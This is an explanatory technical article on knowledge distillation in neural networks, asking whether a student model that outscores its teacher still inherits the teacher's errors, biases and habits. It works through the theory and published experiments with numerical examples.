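# What a Student Model That Surpasses Its Teacher Inherits from the Teacher's Values and Quirks

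## How distillation works and what it means to surpass a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Distillation is now a routine step in making large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

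The student usually ends up somewhat worse than the teacher, but sometimes it ends up better. A higher test score doesn't show whether the student has also inherited the teacher's characteristic errors, preferences, biases and habits of style. Here, "trait" means any stable feature of a model's behaviour other than skill at the task.

### Logits, softmax and the distillation loss

A network that sorts pictures into classes first computes one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It divides each logit z by a number T, the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum over all classes:

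pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is normally 1. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good network will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but still far more often than for a carrot. Suppose the network's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
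| Probability at temperature 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At temperature 1, the output is almost the same as the bare label "BMW". At temperature 4, the classes stay in the same order, but the gap between the probabilities of "truck" and "carrot" is now large enough for a student to learn that a BMW resembles a truck more than a carrot. Probabilities used as training targets are called soft labels, and the information in the probabilities of the answers not chosen is often called dark knowledge.

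A teacher's probabilities can carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that reads handwritten digits, and removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after the researchers raised a single bias term that was far too low, by an amount they tuned on the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

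Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a number, the loss. The standard distillation loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = α × (true-label term) + (1 − α) × (teacher term)

The true-label term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class at temperature 1. The teacher term is −T² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's, both at temperature T. The gradients from soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true-label term. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues set α to zero in their main experiments, so their students learned only from the teacher.

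The teacher term can differ between two students even when their true-label terms are the same. For the BMW image, suppose one student matches the teacher's logits of 8 for BMW, 4 for truck and 0 for carrot, while another swaps the last two and so rates carrot above truck. Both give "BMW" 98.2%, so their true-label terms are identical. The second student's teacher term is higher by 0.07 at temperature 1 and by about 2.5 at temperature 4.

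The teacher term reaches its minimum only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's for every class, even on pictures the teacher gets wrong. The formula does not separate the teacher's skill from its mistakes or habits.

### Ways of distilling a language model

A language model is a classifier too. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it gives a probability to every token that could come next.

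The simplest way to distil such a model is to have the teacher answer a set of prompts and then fine-tune the student on those answers as though they were true labels. This is known as sequence-level distillation (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). It works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as they often are with commercial models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of its distribution. A large sample therefore preserves the soft labels, even though any single answer loses them. If the teacher opens 3% of its answers with a pet phrase, about 3% of the training answers will too.

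A richer method trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token at each position in a fixed text. This requires access to those probabilities and, in its usual form, a vocabulary that both models share.

The weakness of both methods is that the student trains on text that something else wrote, but in use it must continue from its own text, including its early mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher only scores it, token by token. Thinking Machines compares fine-tuning on teacher text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your moves. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

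There is one more choice to make, which is how to measure the gap between the two distributions. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, comes out differently depending on which model supplies the weights:

forward KL = Σ p log(p/q)  reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p)

Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two ways of continuing, and the student increasingly favours the first. As the student's probability for the second falls towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL never rises above 0.69. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, while reverse KL lets it settle on one continuation to which the teacher gives high probability.

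This affects traits directly. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student then answered in Spanish. They tried teacher-written and student-written text, each with forward and reverse KL. In three of the four combinations, the student switched to Spanish almost completely. With student-written text and reverse KL, it largely kept to English, as it had before training. They suspect this is because once an answer has begun in English, even a teacher under Spanish instructions gives English continuations a fair probability, so reverse KL penalizes the student little for producing them. Their teachers start well ahead of the student, so the result concerns how traits transfer and does not yet apply to students that surpass their teachers.

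### Three senses of "surpass"

Papers on distillation report that the student "improves" or "outperforms", and the comparison behind the word varies.

In the digit experiments of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels. In much of the literature, success means only this: the student does far better than the same network trained on labels alone and comes close to its teacher.

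Another common comparison is with the student's own earlier performance. Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, had reached 60% on the AIME'24 mathematics problems after fine-tuning on teacher-written solutions. Thinking Machines raised its score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. A student could make this kind of gain simply by becoming more like its teacher in every respect.

In the strict sense, which matters most here, a student surpasses its teacher by outscoring it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) report a clear case in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Their fine-tuned teacher solved 20.5% of the problems. A student of the same architecture started at 14.4%, and on-policy distillation raised its score above the teacher's.

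A student can surpass a weak teacher and still be no better than the same model trained without one. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with teachers both smaller and larger than their students, and measured how well each model predicted held-out text. Some students outperformed their teachers, but given enough data or compute, distillation could not produce a better model than ordinary training on real text.

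All of these are measurements of skill. None of them tests whether a trait came along.

### Where the student departed

A student that matched its teacher exactly would get the same score, so a student can surpass its teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. Stanton and colleagues make this point about self-distillation, where student and teacher have the same architecture and the student sometimes outperforms the teacher. The best-known case is the "born-again" networks of 2018.

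A student's accuracy, or how often it is right, is distinct from its fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity by the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer, and by the average KL divergence between their full output distributions. In self-distillation with one image classifier, ResNet-56, they found that students with higher fidelity had lower accuracy.

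Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics and distilled it on-policy towards its own earlier, weaker checkpoint. Its performance fell back almost exactly to the old level. It fell to the same low level when they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training overwrites the student's way of reasoning with the teacher's, whatever the teacher's score.

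A student that surpasses its teacher must differ from it, but the difference can be small. Suppose a teacher gets 80% of a test right and its student gets 85%. The student must differ from the teacher on at least 5% of the questions, including some that the teacher got wrong. On the other 95%, it may give the same answers, including all of the teacher's other wrong ones. The test also doesn't constrain behaviour that it doesn't score, which is where most traits would show up. Other measurements are needed to find where the student differs from its teacher and where they match.

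Students' departures from their teachers follow some pattern. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared students and teachers input by input and found that students typically exaggerate the teacher's confidence levels, for instance by being even less sure where the teacher was unsure.

A student can also depart by going further in the direction the teacher took. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, do this on purpose. They compare the teacher with a reference model, typically the student before training, and aim the student at

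log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [log(teacher) − log(reference)]

With λ at 1 this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With λ above 1 the student overshoots the teacher, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and coding a single student outscored all of the specialist teachers it learned from. But the formula applies to every difference between the teacher and the reference, useful or not. If the reference chooses evenly between two turns of phrase and the teacher favours one by 4 to 1, a student trained to the optimum with λ at 1.5 will favour it by 8 to 1. This ratio is calculated from the formula, and Yang and colleagues did not test for it. They did find that with λ below 1 both the student's score and the length of its answers fell between those of the reference and the teacher, so a, habit changed along with a skill. A student that surpasses its teacher this way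 could well show the teacher's quirks more strongly than the teacher does.

### Why inheritance needs a control student

Counting how often a student and teacher agree doesn't measure inheritance, because good models agree anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least that many. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 25%. A student that improves will therefore tend to agree more with any good teacher, including those that didn't train it.

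Even shared mistakes are limited evidence that one model learned from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models from a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Shared training text and questions with one tempting wrong answer could produce much of this agreement without any model having learned from another.

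The background level of agreement between models also seems to be rising. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences of a document different models pick out, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. The remaining agreement was +0.056 between two models from 2024 and +0.178 between two from 2026. A level of agreement that looked like inheritance two years ago may now be ordinary.

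The remedy is a control student, trained the same way but with a different teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained one on an independent teacher and measured how closely it matched the original teacher. It often matched nearly as well as the original teacher's own student did. In those cases, most of the agreement came from student and teacher both being good at the task, and only the small remainder was evidence of copying.

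To measure how much of a trait a student inherits, the control student's teacher should be as similar as possible to the real teacher but lack the trait. Suppose a teacher recommends the same city in 40% of its travel answers, and its student does so in 12%, up from 4% before training. If the control student recommends that city in 10%, only two of the eight points come from the teacher's trait. The other six come from fine-tuning on travel answers, which makes a model more likely to name cities even when the teacher lacks the trait. Comparing the student only with its own starting point takes no extra work, but it doesn't separate the effect of this teacher from the effect of training in general. The control matters most in research on subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, and reading the data would not reveal the transfer.

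## Why training on a model's answers can give a better model

In self-distillation, the student often scores higher than its teacher, even though it usually trains on the same examples and gets no new information about the task. The teacher learned its answers from labels that the student could have used directly.

In *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), Pham, Cho and colleagues tested whether a student surpasses its teacher only when the teacher is badly trained. Several earlier papers had used weak teachers, including one that classified 80.5% of the test pictures correctly in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Pham and colleagues trained a teacher that reached 97.16%, and its student reached 97.40%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the teacher reached 78.22% and the student 80.71%.

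There are several explanations for the gain, and more than one may be right. The important question for inheritance is how much the gain depends on the particular teacher. If a method without a teacher gives the same gain, a student can improve that way without picking up anything peculiar to its teacher. The experiments behind these explanations compared scores and did not test for traits, so they are only indirect evidence about inheritance, through the mechanism they support.

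### Shrinking the noise a second time

A model that fits every label exactly also fits the errors in the labels. Training therefore usually includes regularization, a penalty or other device that favours simpler functions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) showed that self-distillation applies the regularization again. The paper uses kernel regression, a classical way of fitting a function to data, because its solution has an exact formula.

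The formula splits the training labels into separate patterns, or directions, each with a strength s. Smooth patterns that run across many examples tend to be strong, and jagged ones tend to be weak. Of each direction, the fitted model keeps

share kept = s / (s + c)

where a larger c means a heavier penalty. A strong direction comes through almost intact, while a weak one nearly vanishes. The student trains on answers that the teacher has already shrunk, and shrinks them again. If c stays the same, it keeps the square of the teacher's share.

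Suppose three directions have strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, and c is 1. The shares kept are then 0.909, 0.5 and 0.091. Suppose also that the true values are (1, 0, 0), but noise has changed the labels to (1, 0.6, 0.6).

| | Values in the three directions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.720 |
| Teacher | 0.909, 0.300, 0.055 | 0.101 |
| Student after one round | 0.826, 0.150, 0.005 | 0.053 |
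| After two rounds | 0.751, 0.075, 0.000 | 0.067 |
| After three rounds | 0.683, 0.038, 0.000 | 0.102 |

The first round nearly halves the error because it removes most of the remaining noise in the second direction and only a little of the true signal in the first. After that, little noise is left, so each further round mainly removes signal. By the third round, the student is slightly worse than the original teacher.

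In this example, giving the teacher a heavier penalty works less well than training a student on its answers. With c at 2.1, a single round of training keeps 0.826 of the signal, as the student does, but it keeps 0.32 of the noise in the second direction, where the student keeps 0.25. The error is 0.068, and no other value of c does noticeably better. Training the student squares the shares, which separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply than one heavier penalty can.

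In the setting that Mobahi and colleagues analyse, c changes from round to round because they hold the permitted training error fixed. They prove that the ratio of the share kept of a strong direction to the share kept of a weak one grows at least exponentially with the number of rounds. The targets also shrink each round, until a model that always predicts zero is within the permitted error, and every model from then on predicts zero. At least (r − 1)/κ rounds are possible before this happens, where r is the size of the original labels relative to the permitted error and κ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest.

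They also ran long chains of self-distillation with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds. Test accuracy rose above the teacher's and then declined, as the theory predicts. The proof covers only squared error and kernel models, which describe only extremely wide neural networks well. In the experiments, test accuracy also rose and fell similarly with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use.

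Many networks train with little or no explicit penalty, so it isn't obvious what self-distillation would be amplifying in them. Nagarajan and colleagues give an answer based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Gradient descent learns strong directions first. In linear regression, after training for time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−st) of a direction of strength s. A student trained for time t on the answers of a teacher trained for time T has learned

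(1 − e^(−st)) × (1 − e^(−sT))

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that when a student and an ordinarily trained model have learned the same share of a strong direction, the student has learned strictly less of every weaker one. Suppose both have learned 81% of the strong direction, the student by learning 90% of the 90% its teacher learned. The ordinary model has then learned 15% of a direction one-tenth as strong, and the student only 4%.

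The proof comes down to a property of concave functions. Write a and b for the shares of the strong direction that the student's and the teacher's own training would each leave unlearned, and k for the strength of the weaker direction divided by that of the stronger. The difference between the two models in the weaker direction is

aᵏ + bᵏ − (ab)ᵏ − (a + b − ab)ᵏ

The numbers a and b have the same sum as ab and a + b − ab, but they are closer together. Since k is below 1, raising each number to the power k gives the closer pair the larger sum, so the difference is positive. The theorem assumes squared error, weights that start at zero and infinitely small training steps. Nagarajan and colleagues then found the same pattern in experiments on small neural networks trained with cross-entropy.

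This should help most when labels are noisy, since wrong labels lie mainly in the weak directions. When Nagarajan and colleagues changed a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training labels to random wrong classes, a teacher scored 69.8% and its self-distilled student 72.7%. The student fitted the wrong labels even less than the teacher had, an instance of their wider finding that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels.

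Extra shrinkage can also do harm. If the teacher hasn't fully learned a useful direction, the student will learn even less of it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a ResNet-18 that classified only 78% of its training pictures correctly produced a student with the same test score, 69.35%. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, a small language model scored 83.5% and its student scored 82.5%. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-100, a teacher that fitted all of its training data improved its student, while one that fitted only half made its student worse.

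In principle, the same improvement is possible without a teacher. Mobahi and colleagues prove that, for every round of self-distillation, ordinary training on the original labels with a modified kernel gives exactly the same function. Using a teacher is a convenient way to apply this regularization without having to design it.

Pham and colleagues offer a related explanation, that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A network is in a flat minimum when small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and such networks often do better on new data. Their students on CIFAR-10 ended up in flatter minima than their teachers. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first student beat its teacher by 95.94% to 95.23% although its minimum was slightly sharper on both of their measures, so flatness can't be the whole cause. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which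 looks for flat minima directly and uses no teacher. On CIFAR-10 it scored higher than every first-round student, so this gain, too, seems possible without a teacher.

### Mixing the teacher's answers with the labels

The examples so far leave open when a student is certain to improve. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, settle this for one simple model. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, and it shrinks each direction by s/(s + λ), as in the table. The student trains on a mixture:

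target = (1 − ξ) × label + ξ × teacher's answer

With ξ at 1 the student sees only the teacher's answers, as in the table. Most work keeps ξ between 0 and 1, but Dang and colleagues allow any value, including negative ones. Let R be the teacher's mean squared error on new data, D the mean squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student with ξ at 1, and C the average product of those two models' errors. The best mixture and its error are then

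ξ* = (R − C) / D  error = R − (R − C)² / D

They also show that R − C equals −(λ/2) times R′(λ), the slope of the teacher's error as the penalty rises. So if the two models differ, the optimally mixed student strictly beats its teacher at every penalty where this slope isn't zero. The result requires no assumption about how the data arose, and it holds even when the test data come from a different distribution.

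Along a single direction, the teacher keeps a share s/(s + λ), where λ is the penalty, and the student keeps the square of that share. The difference is λs/(s + λ)², which is λ times the rate at which the teacher's share would fall if λ rose. The gap between teacher and student therefore shows how the teacher would change under a slightly different penalty, and mixing the two has an effect like raising or lowering the penalty, whichever helps.

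The best value, ξ*, is positive if the penalty was too light and negative if it was too heavy. For the teacher in the table, whose penalty was too light, ξ* is 1.26. Because this is above 1, it puts negative weight on the noisy labels. The error falls to 0.050, slightly below the plain student's 0.053. With λ at 10, the penalty is too heavy, and the teacher in the same example has an error of 0.253, nearly all of it from lost signal. ξ* is then about −1.9, and the error falls to 0.023.

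As this last case shows, a student can be far better than its teacher overall and still show one of the teacher's errors more strongly. The student's total error is less than a tenth of the teacher's, but the small amount of noise the teacher kept in the second direction grows from 0.055 to 0.148 in the student. This happens because the correction restores everything the teacher shrank, including the noise.

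A student can beat a badly tuned teacher more easily than a well tuned one. At the penalty that is best for the teacher, the slope is zero and the student of that teacher gains nothing. A student of some other teacher may still do better than the best teacher, as in the table. Dang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, based on how sharply the teacher's error curves around its minimum. The condition held for two of their four datasets, one on blog comments and one on air quality, and in both the best student beat the best teacher. It failed for a crime dataset and for CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network, where the best student only tied the best teacher.

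They also find that repeated distillation doesn't have to make the model worse. If each round starts from the previous round's mixed labels and uses the best ξ, the error never rises, because setting ξ to 0 leaves the model unchanged. The models in the table get worse because ξ is fixed at 1 in every round.

All of this assumes access to the original labels. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, drops this assumption. In its setting, someone can query the teacher and has new, unlabelled inputs, but has neither the training data nor the teacher's weights. They train a student on the teacher's answers to the new inputs and then combine the two models' predictions, again with a weight ξ that can take any value.

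With the best ξ, this combination beats the teacher for almost every choice of the teacher's and the student's penalties. The proof covers ridge regression in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow together. The new inputs don't have to resemble the teacher's training data. On the blog dataset, the combination beat the teacher even when the inputs were random Gaussian noise. But with the penalties fixed, adding more inputs can increase the error of the best combination.

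Dang and colleagues show that no method can reliably find the best ξ from the teacher's answers alone. They compare two possible worlds. In the first, the true answers are the teacher's predictions plus random noise, so the best ξ is 0. In the second, they are the student's predictions plus random noise, so the best ξ is 1. The unlabelled inputs and the teacher's answers are identical in both worlds, so no method can use them to tell which value is right. A small set of labelled examples solves the problem. The examples are used only to estimate three averages, and no further training is needed.

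The teacher's answers give the student a direction to move in, but they don't show whether that direction is an improvement. That information has to come from real labels or from a prior assumption, such as a preference for simple functions.

### Smoothing the labels without a teacher

Label smoothing is an even simpler way to soften the targets. It moves a little probability from the correct answer evenly to all the others. A picture of a BMW might get the target 90% BMW, 5% garbage truck and 5% carrot. If the target were 100% BMW, the loss would keep falling as the network pushed BMW's logit further above the others. With the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when BMW's logit is 2.9 above each of the others, and it rises if the network becomes more confident than that.

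*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing has improved image classification, speech recognition and machine translation, and shows that it also brings a network's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) argues that smoothing helps by countering wrong labels. Its theory predicts a single best amount of smoothing for partly mislabelled data, and its experiments match that prediction. Intuitively, if one label in ten is wrong at random, a label reading "BMW" justifies only 90% confidence.

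A teacher's soft label does something similar but contains more information. In the earlier BMW example at temperature 4, 33.5% of the probability went to wrong answers, with far more of it on truck than on carrot. Label smoothing could also put 33.5% on wrong answers, but it would give truck and carrot 16.75% each.

Some researchers think the first part explains much of the benefit. Nagarajan and colleagues recount that Yuan, Tay and colleagues argued in 2020 that similarities between classes can't be the only explanation, because distillation can help even when the student learns nothing about how the teacher divided its probability among the wrong answers. Also in 2020, Zhang and Sabuncu interpreted self-distillation as label smoothing that varies between examples. According to Pham and colleagues, Zhang and Sabuncu found that students did better when their teachers' predictions were more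 diverse. This is a correlation, and teachers with more diverse predictions may differ in other ways too.

These versions differ in how much teacher-specific information they use. Uniform smoothing uses none, smoothing that varies by example uses one number per example (the teacher's confidence), and a full soft label for a hundred classes has 99 independent numbers. Even the teacher's confidence is probably not very specific to that teacher, since a blurred photograph is hard for most networks. If uniform smoothing can reproduce a student's gain, the student didn't need to take any trait from its teacher to get it. A network trained with label smoothing is therefore a useful comparison. But if it matches the student's score, that doesn't show that the student is free of the teacher's traits, because the student was still trained on the full soft labels.

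There is also good evidence that smoothing doesn't fully explain the benefit. Müller and colleagues found that teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students, which would be hard to explain if students benefited only from softer targets. The likely reason is that label smoothing trains the teacher to treat all wrong answers alike, so the student can't learn from the differences between them, such as between truck and carrot.

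### Soft labels as estimates of the true probabilities

Some inputs don't have one certain answer. Suppose a photograph is too dark to identify the vehicle in it, and 70% of pictures like it show a truck and 30% show a car. Each picture's label is only "truck" or "car", so a model trained on labels has to see many similar pictures to estimate the 70%. A teacher that puts the probability near 70% gives the student that information with a single picture. Menon, Rawat and colleagues developed this view of distillation in 2021.

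Training on the teacher's answers can help by reducing variance. If p is the true probability of "truck", an estimate of p from n labels has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is 0.7, so the expected squared error is 0.21/n, and with ten labels the typical error is about 14 percentage points. Suppose the teacher gives 65%. Its squared error is 0.0025, and it would take 84 labels to do as well. The student therefore learns more from the teacher until it has more than 84 labels. This is consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that, with enough data, distillation no longer produces a better model than ordinary training.

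This account explains why a student can beat the same network trained on labels, but not why it would beat its teacher. Nagarajan and colleagues also criticise the theory for relying on a student that copies its teacher faithfully. To beat its teacher, the student has to average out some of the teacher's errors, which is a form of the shrinkage described above. If the teacher gives 65% for one dark photograph and 75% for a nearly identical one, a student that treats the two alike will settle around 70%.

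In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li reject a different explanation that is also called variance. It is the common view that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, help because any one network may have turned out badly by chance. When they trained ten copies of a network on CIFAR-100, the copies' accuracies typically varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point, yet averaging their outputs often added about five points. On artificial data without the structure of real photographs, the accuracies varied more and averaging didn't help.

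The student needs accurate probabilities, which can come from any source. A hundred people's votes on each photograph would work as well as a teacher model. On this account, anything peculiar to one teacher is an error in the estimate and can only reduce the gain, but the student still receives it.

### Features that the student missed

Allen-Zhu and Li base their explanation on the fact that most things can be recognised in more than one way. A network can identify a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but some show only one.

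Their simplified example has two classes with two features each. In 80% of the pictures both features of the correct class are present, and in the other 20% only one is. A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature for each class, and which one it learns depends on its random starting weights. That is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures. These pictures then have almost no further effect on the weights, and the network memorises the remaining 10% without learning the second feature. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on new ones.

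An ensemble of such networks has collectively learned all the features. Its soft labels carry information about features that an individual network missed, even on pictures that every network classifies correctly. Suppose the headlights in a picture of a car look a little like a cat's eyes. An ensemble that has learned this cat feature gives the car a score of 2 and the cat 0.1, while a network that hasn't learned it gives the cat 0. To match the 0.1, the student must learn to detect the cat feature, although it already classifies the car correctly. This is a precise version of what others call dark knowledge.

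Self-distillation works like an ensemble of two networks. One network trains on the labels, then continues training to match a second network that started from different random weights. It keeps the features it found itself and adds its teacher's. In the example, each network lacks half of the features, but on average only a quarter are missing from both, so the error on new pictures falls from 10% to about 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove in general that if μ is the share of pictures with only one feature, a single network's error is about 0.5μ, a self-distilled student's is at most 0.26μ, and a student of a large enough ensemble makes almost no errors.

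The proof needs strong assumptions. The networks have two layers, there are many classes, every label is correct, and the features don't overlap. The training rule also favours the result because, unlike the usual rule, it raises the student's outputs where they are below the teacher's but never lowers them where they are higher. The student therefore learns the teacher's features, and the rule doesn't push it to lose features that only it has learned.

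Experiments with standard networks support parts of the theory. On CIFAR-100, networks of one type averaged 71.66% when trained on labels, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.85%. A student of the ensemble scored 73.74%, above the individual networks but below its teacher. A self-distilled student, taught by a single network of the same type, scored 73.14%, which is also above the average for such networks. In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave new networks only an eighth of the intermediate signals from a pretrained one. In one case, single networks lost 5.3 points but their ensemble lost only 1.6, which suggests that the same pictures can be recognised from different evidence.

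They also found that self-distillation generally doesn't improve kernel models, whose features stay fixed during training. This seems to conflict with the shrinkage account, which Mobahi and colleagues proved for kernel models. The test was demanding, since it compared one student with the best of ten ordinary models. The ridge regression results also suggest how both findings could hold. A student trained only on its teacher's answers improves on a teacher whose penalty was too light, so a kernel model that has already shrunk enough wouldn't improve this way.

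Pham and colleagues raise a more direct objection. If every round of self-distillation adds features, further rounds should keep helping. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% after one round, then fell to 95.58% after the second and was 95.62% after the third. The theory predicts that the gains halve each time, so a second gain could easily be lost in noise, but a fall back to the starting level is harder to explain. In two of the twelve settings they report, however, accuracy rose in all three rounds.

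Nagarajan and colleagues note that distillation also helps linear models, whose features are fixed, so learning new features can't explain the improvement there. They also found that switching to the teacher's labels late in training was enough to improve the student on CIFAR-100, although feature learning probably happens early. The multiple-features account may therefore explain only some of the improvement. In their work on born-again networks, Furlanello and colleagues tested the role of the wrong-answer probabilities more directly by shuffling them.

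This explanation depends more than the others on the particular teacher. The student improves because the teacher happened to learn features that the student had missed. Another teacher with the same architecture, training data and score would have passed on different features. The student also learns how the teacher represents the pictures, including the faint resemblance between headlights and a cat's eyes.

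The theory covers only features that really belong to their class. But if a teacher recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, its soft labels will give "car" slightly more probability whenever an image shows a road, and a student that matches those labels closely will presumably learn to rely on roads too.

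## Which of the teacher's errors the theory says will survive

A student that has learned from its teacher to rely on roads when recognising cars has copied one error, but it may have improved on others. A fairly precise theory describes which errors it copies, and line fitting is a simple example. Suppose the truth is a straight line, and the student can only draw straight lines. The teacher's curve slopes a little too steeply and also wiggles. The student draws the best straight line through that curve, which can match its slope but not its wiggles. It therefore copies the error in slope in full and drops the wiggles, which makes it more accurate than its teacher.

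### The gain equals the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this picture into a theorem. They wanted to explain weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one and often ends up better than it. Their student has a fixed set of features, learned in pretraining, and further training only chooses how to combine them. They call the mean squared difference between the trained student and its teacher the misfit, and they prove that

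student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are mean squared differences from the truth.

The proof is geometric. It treats every possible function as a point, and the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher. The truth is also reachable. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, and it is already as close as it can get. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

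This result requires that the student can represent the truth exactly, that it has unlimited data, and that the set of functions it can reach is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. A second theorem relaxes the first two conditions but adds some error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classifiers.

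In simulations with small neural networks, Charikar and colleagues found that students' errors were lower than their teachers' by almost exactly the misfit. The match was looser on real data about molecules. For students trained on eight teachers to predict one property, lipophilicity, each student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the theory's prediction, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The researchers didn't plant a trait in any teacher or train a control student.

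A large misfit is a good sign only if the student has better features than the teacher. When Charikar and colleagues had the model with good features teach the one with poor features, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same reversal happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one.

### A 94% improvement that leaves the systematic error alone

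Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the teacher's error into the part that the student can represent, which it keeps, and the part that it can't, which it drops. For a student that can reach every linear combination of its features, the split is exact:

teacher's error = kept part + dropped part

student's error = kept part + A

Here A is the error the student would make even if it had trained on perfect labels, because its features can't fully express the truth. The student beats its teacher when the dropped part is larger than A. If A is zero, the gain equals the dropped part, which is also the misfit.

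Suppose A is zero, and the teacher's error is 0.5 in the slope, which the student can represent, and 2 in the wiggles, which it can't.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error in the wiggles | 2 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 4.25 | 0.25 |

The squared error falls by 94%, but the systematic error doesn't change. Anyone who saw only the totals would probably guess that the student had lost most of its teacher's errors, including the systematic ones.

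The student's error depends on which direction the teacher's error lies in, not just on its total size. In an example from Li and Cai, A is 2 and the teachers have an average error of 5, made up of a 4 and a 1. The student's error is 3 if the 4 lies in the direction the student drops, but 6, worse than its teachers', if the 4 lies in the direction it keeps. A less accurate teacher can therefore produce a better student. The teacher in the table has an error of 4.25 and its student has an error of 0.25, while a teacher whose only fault was an error of 1 in the slope would produce a student with an error of 1.

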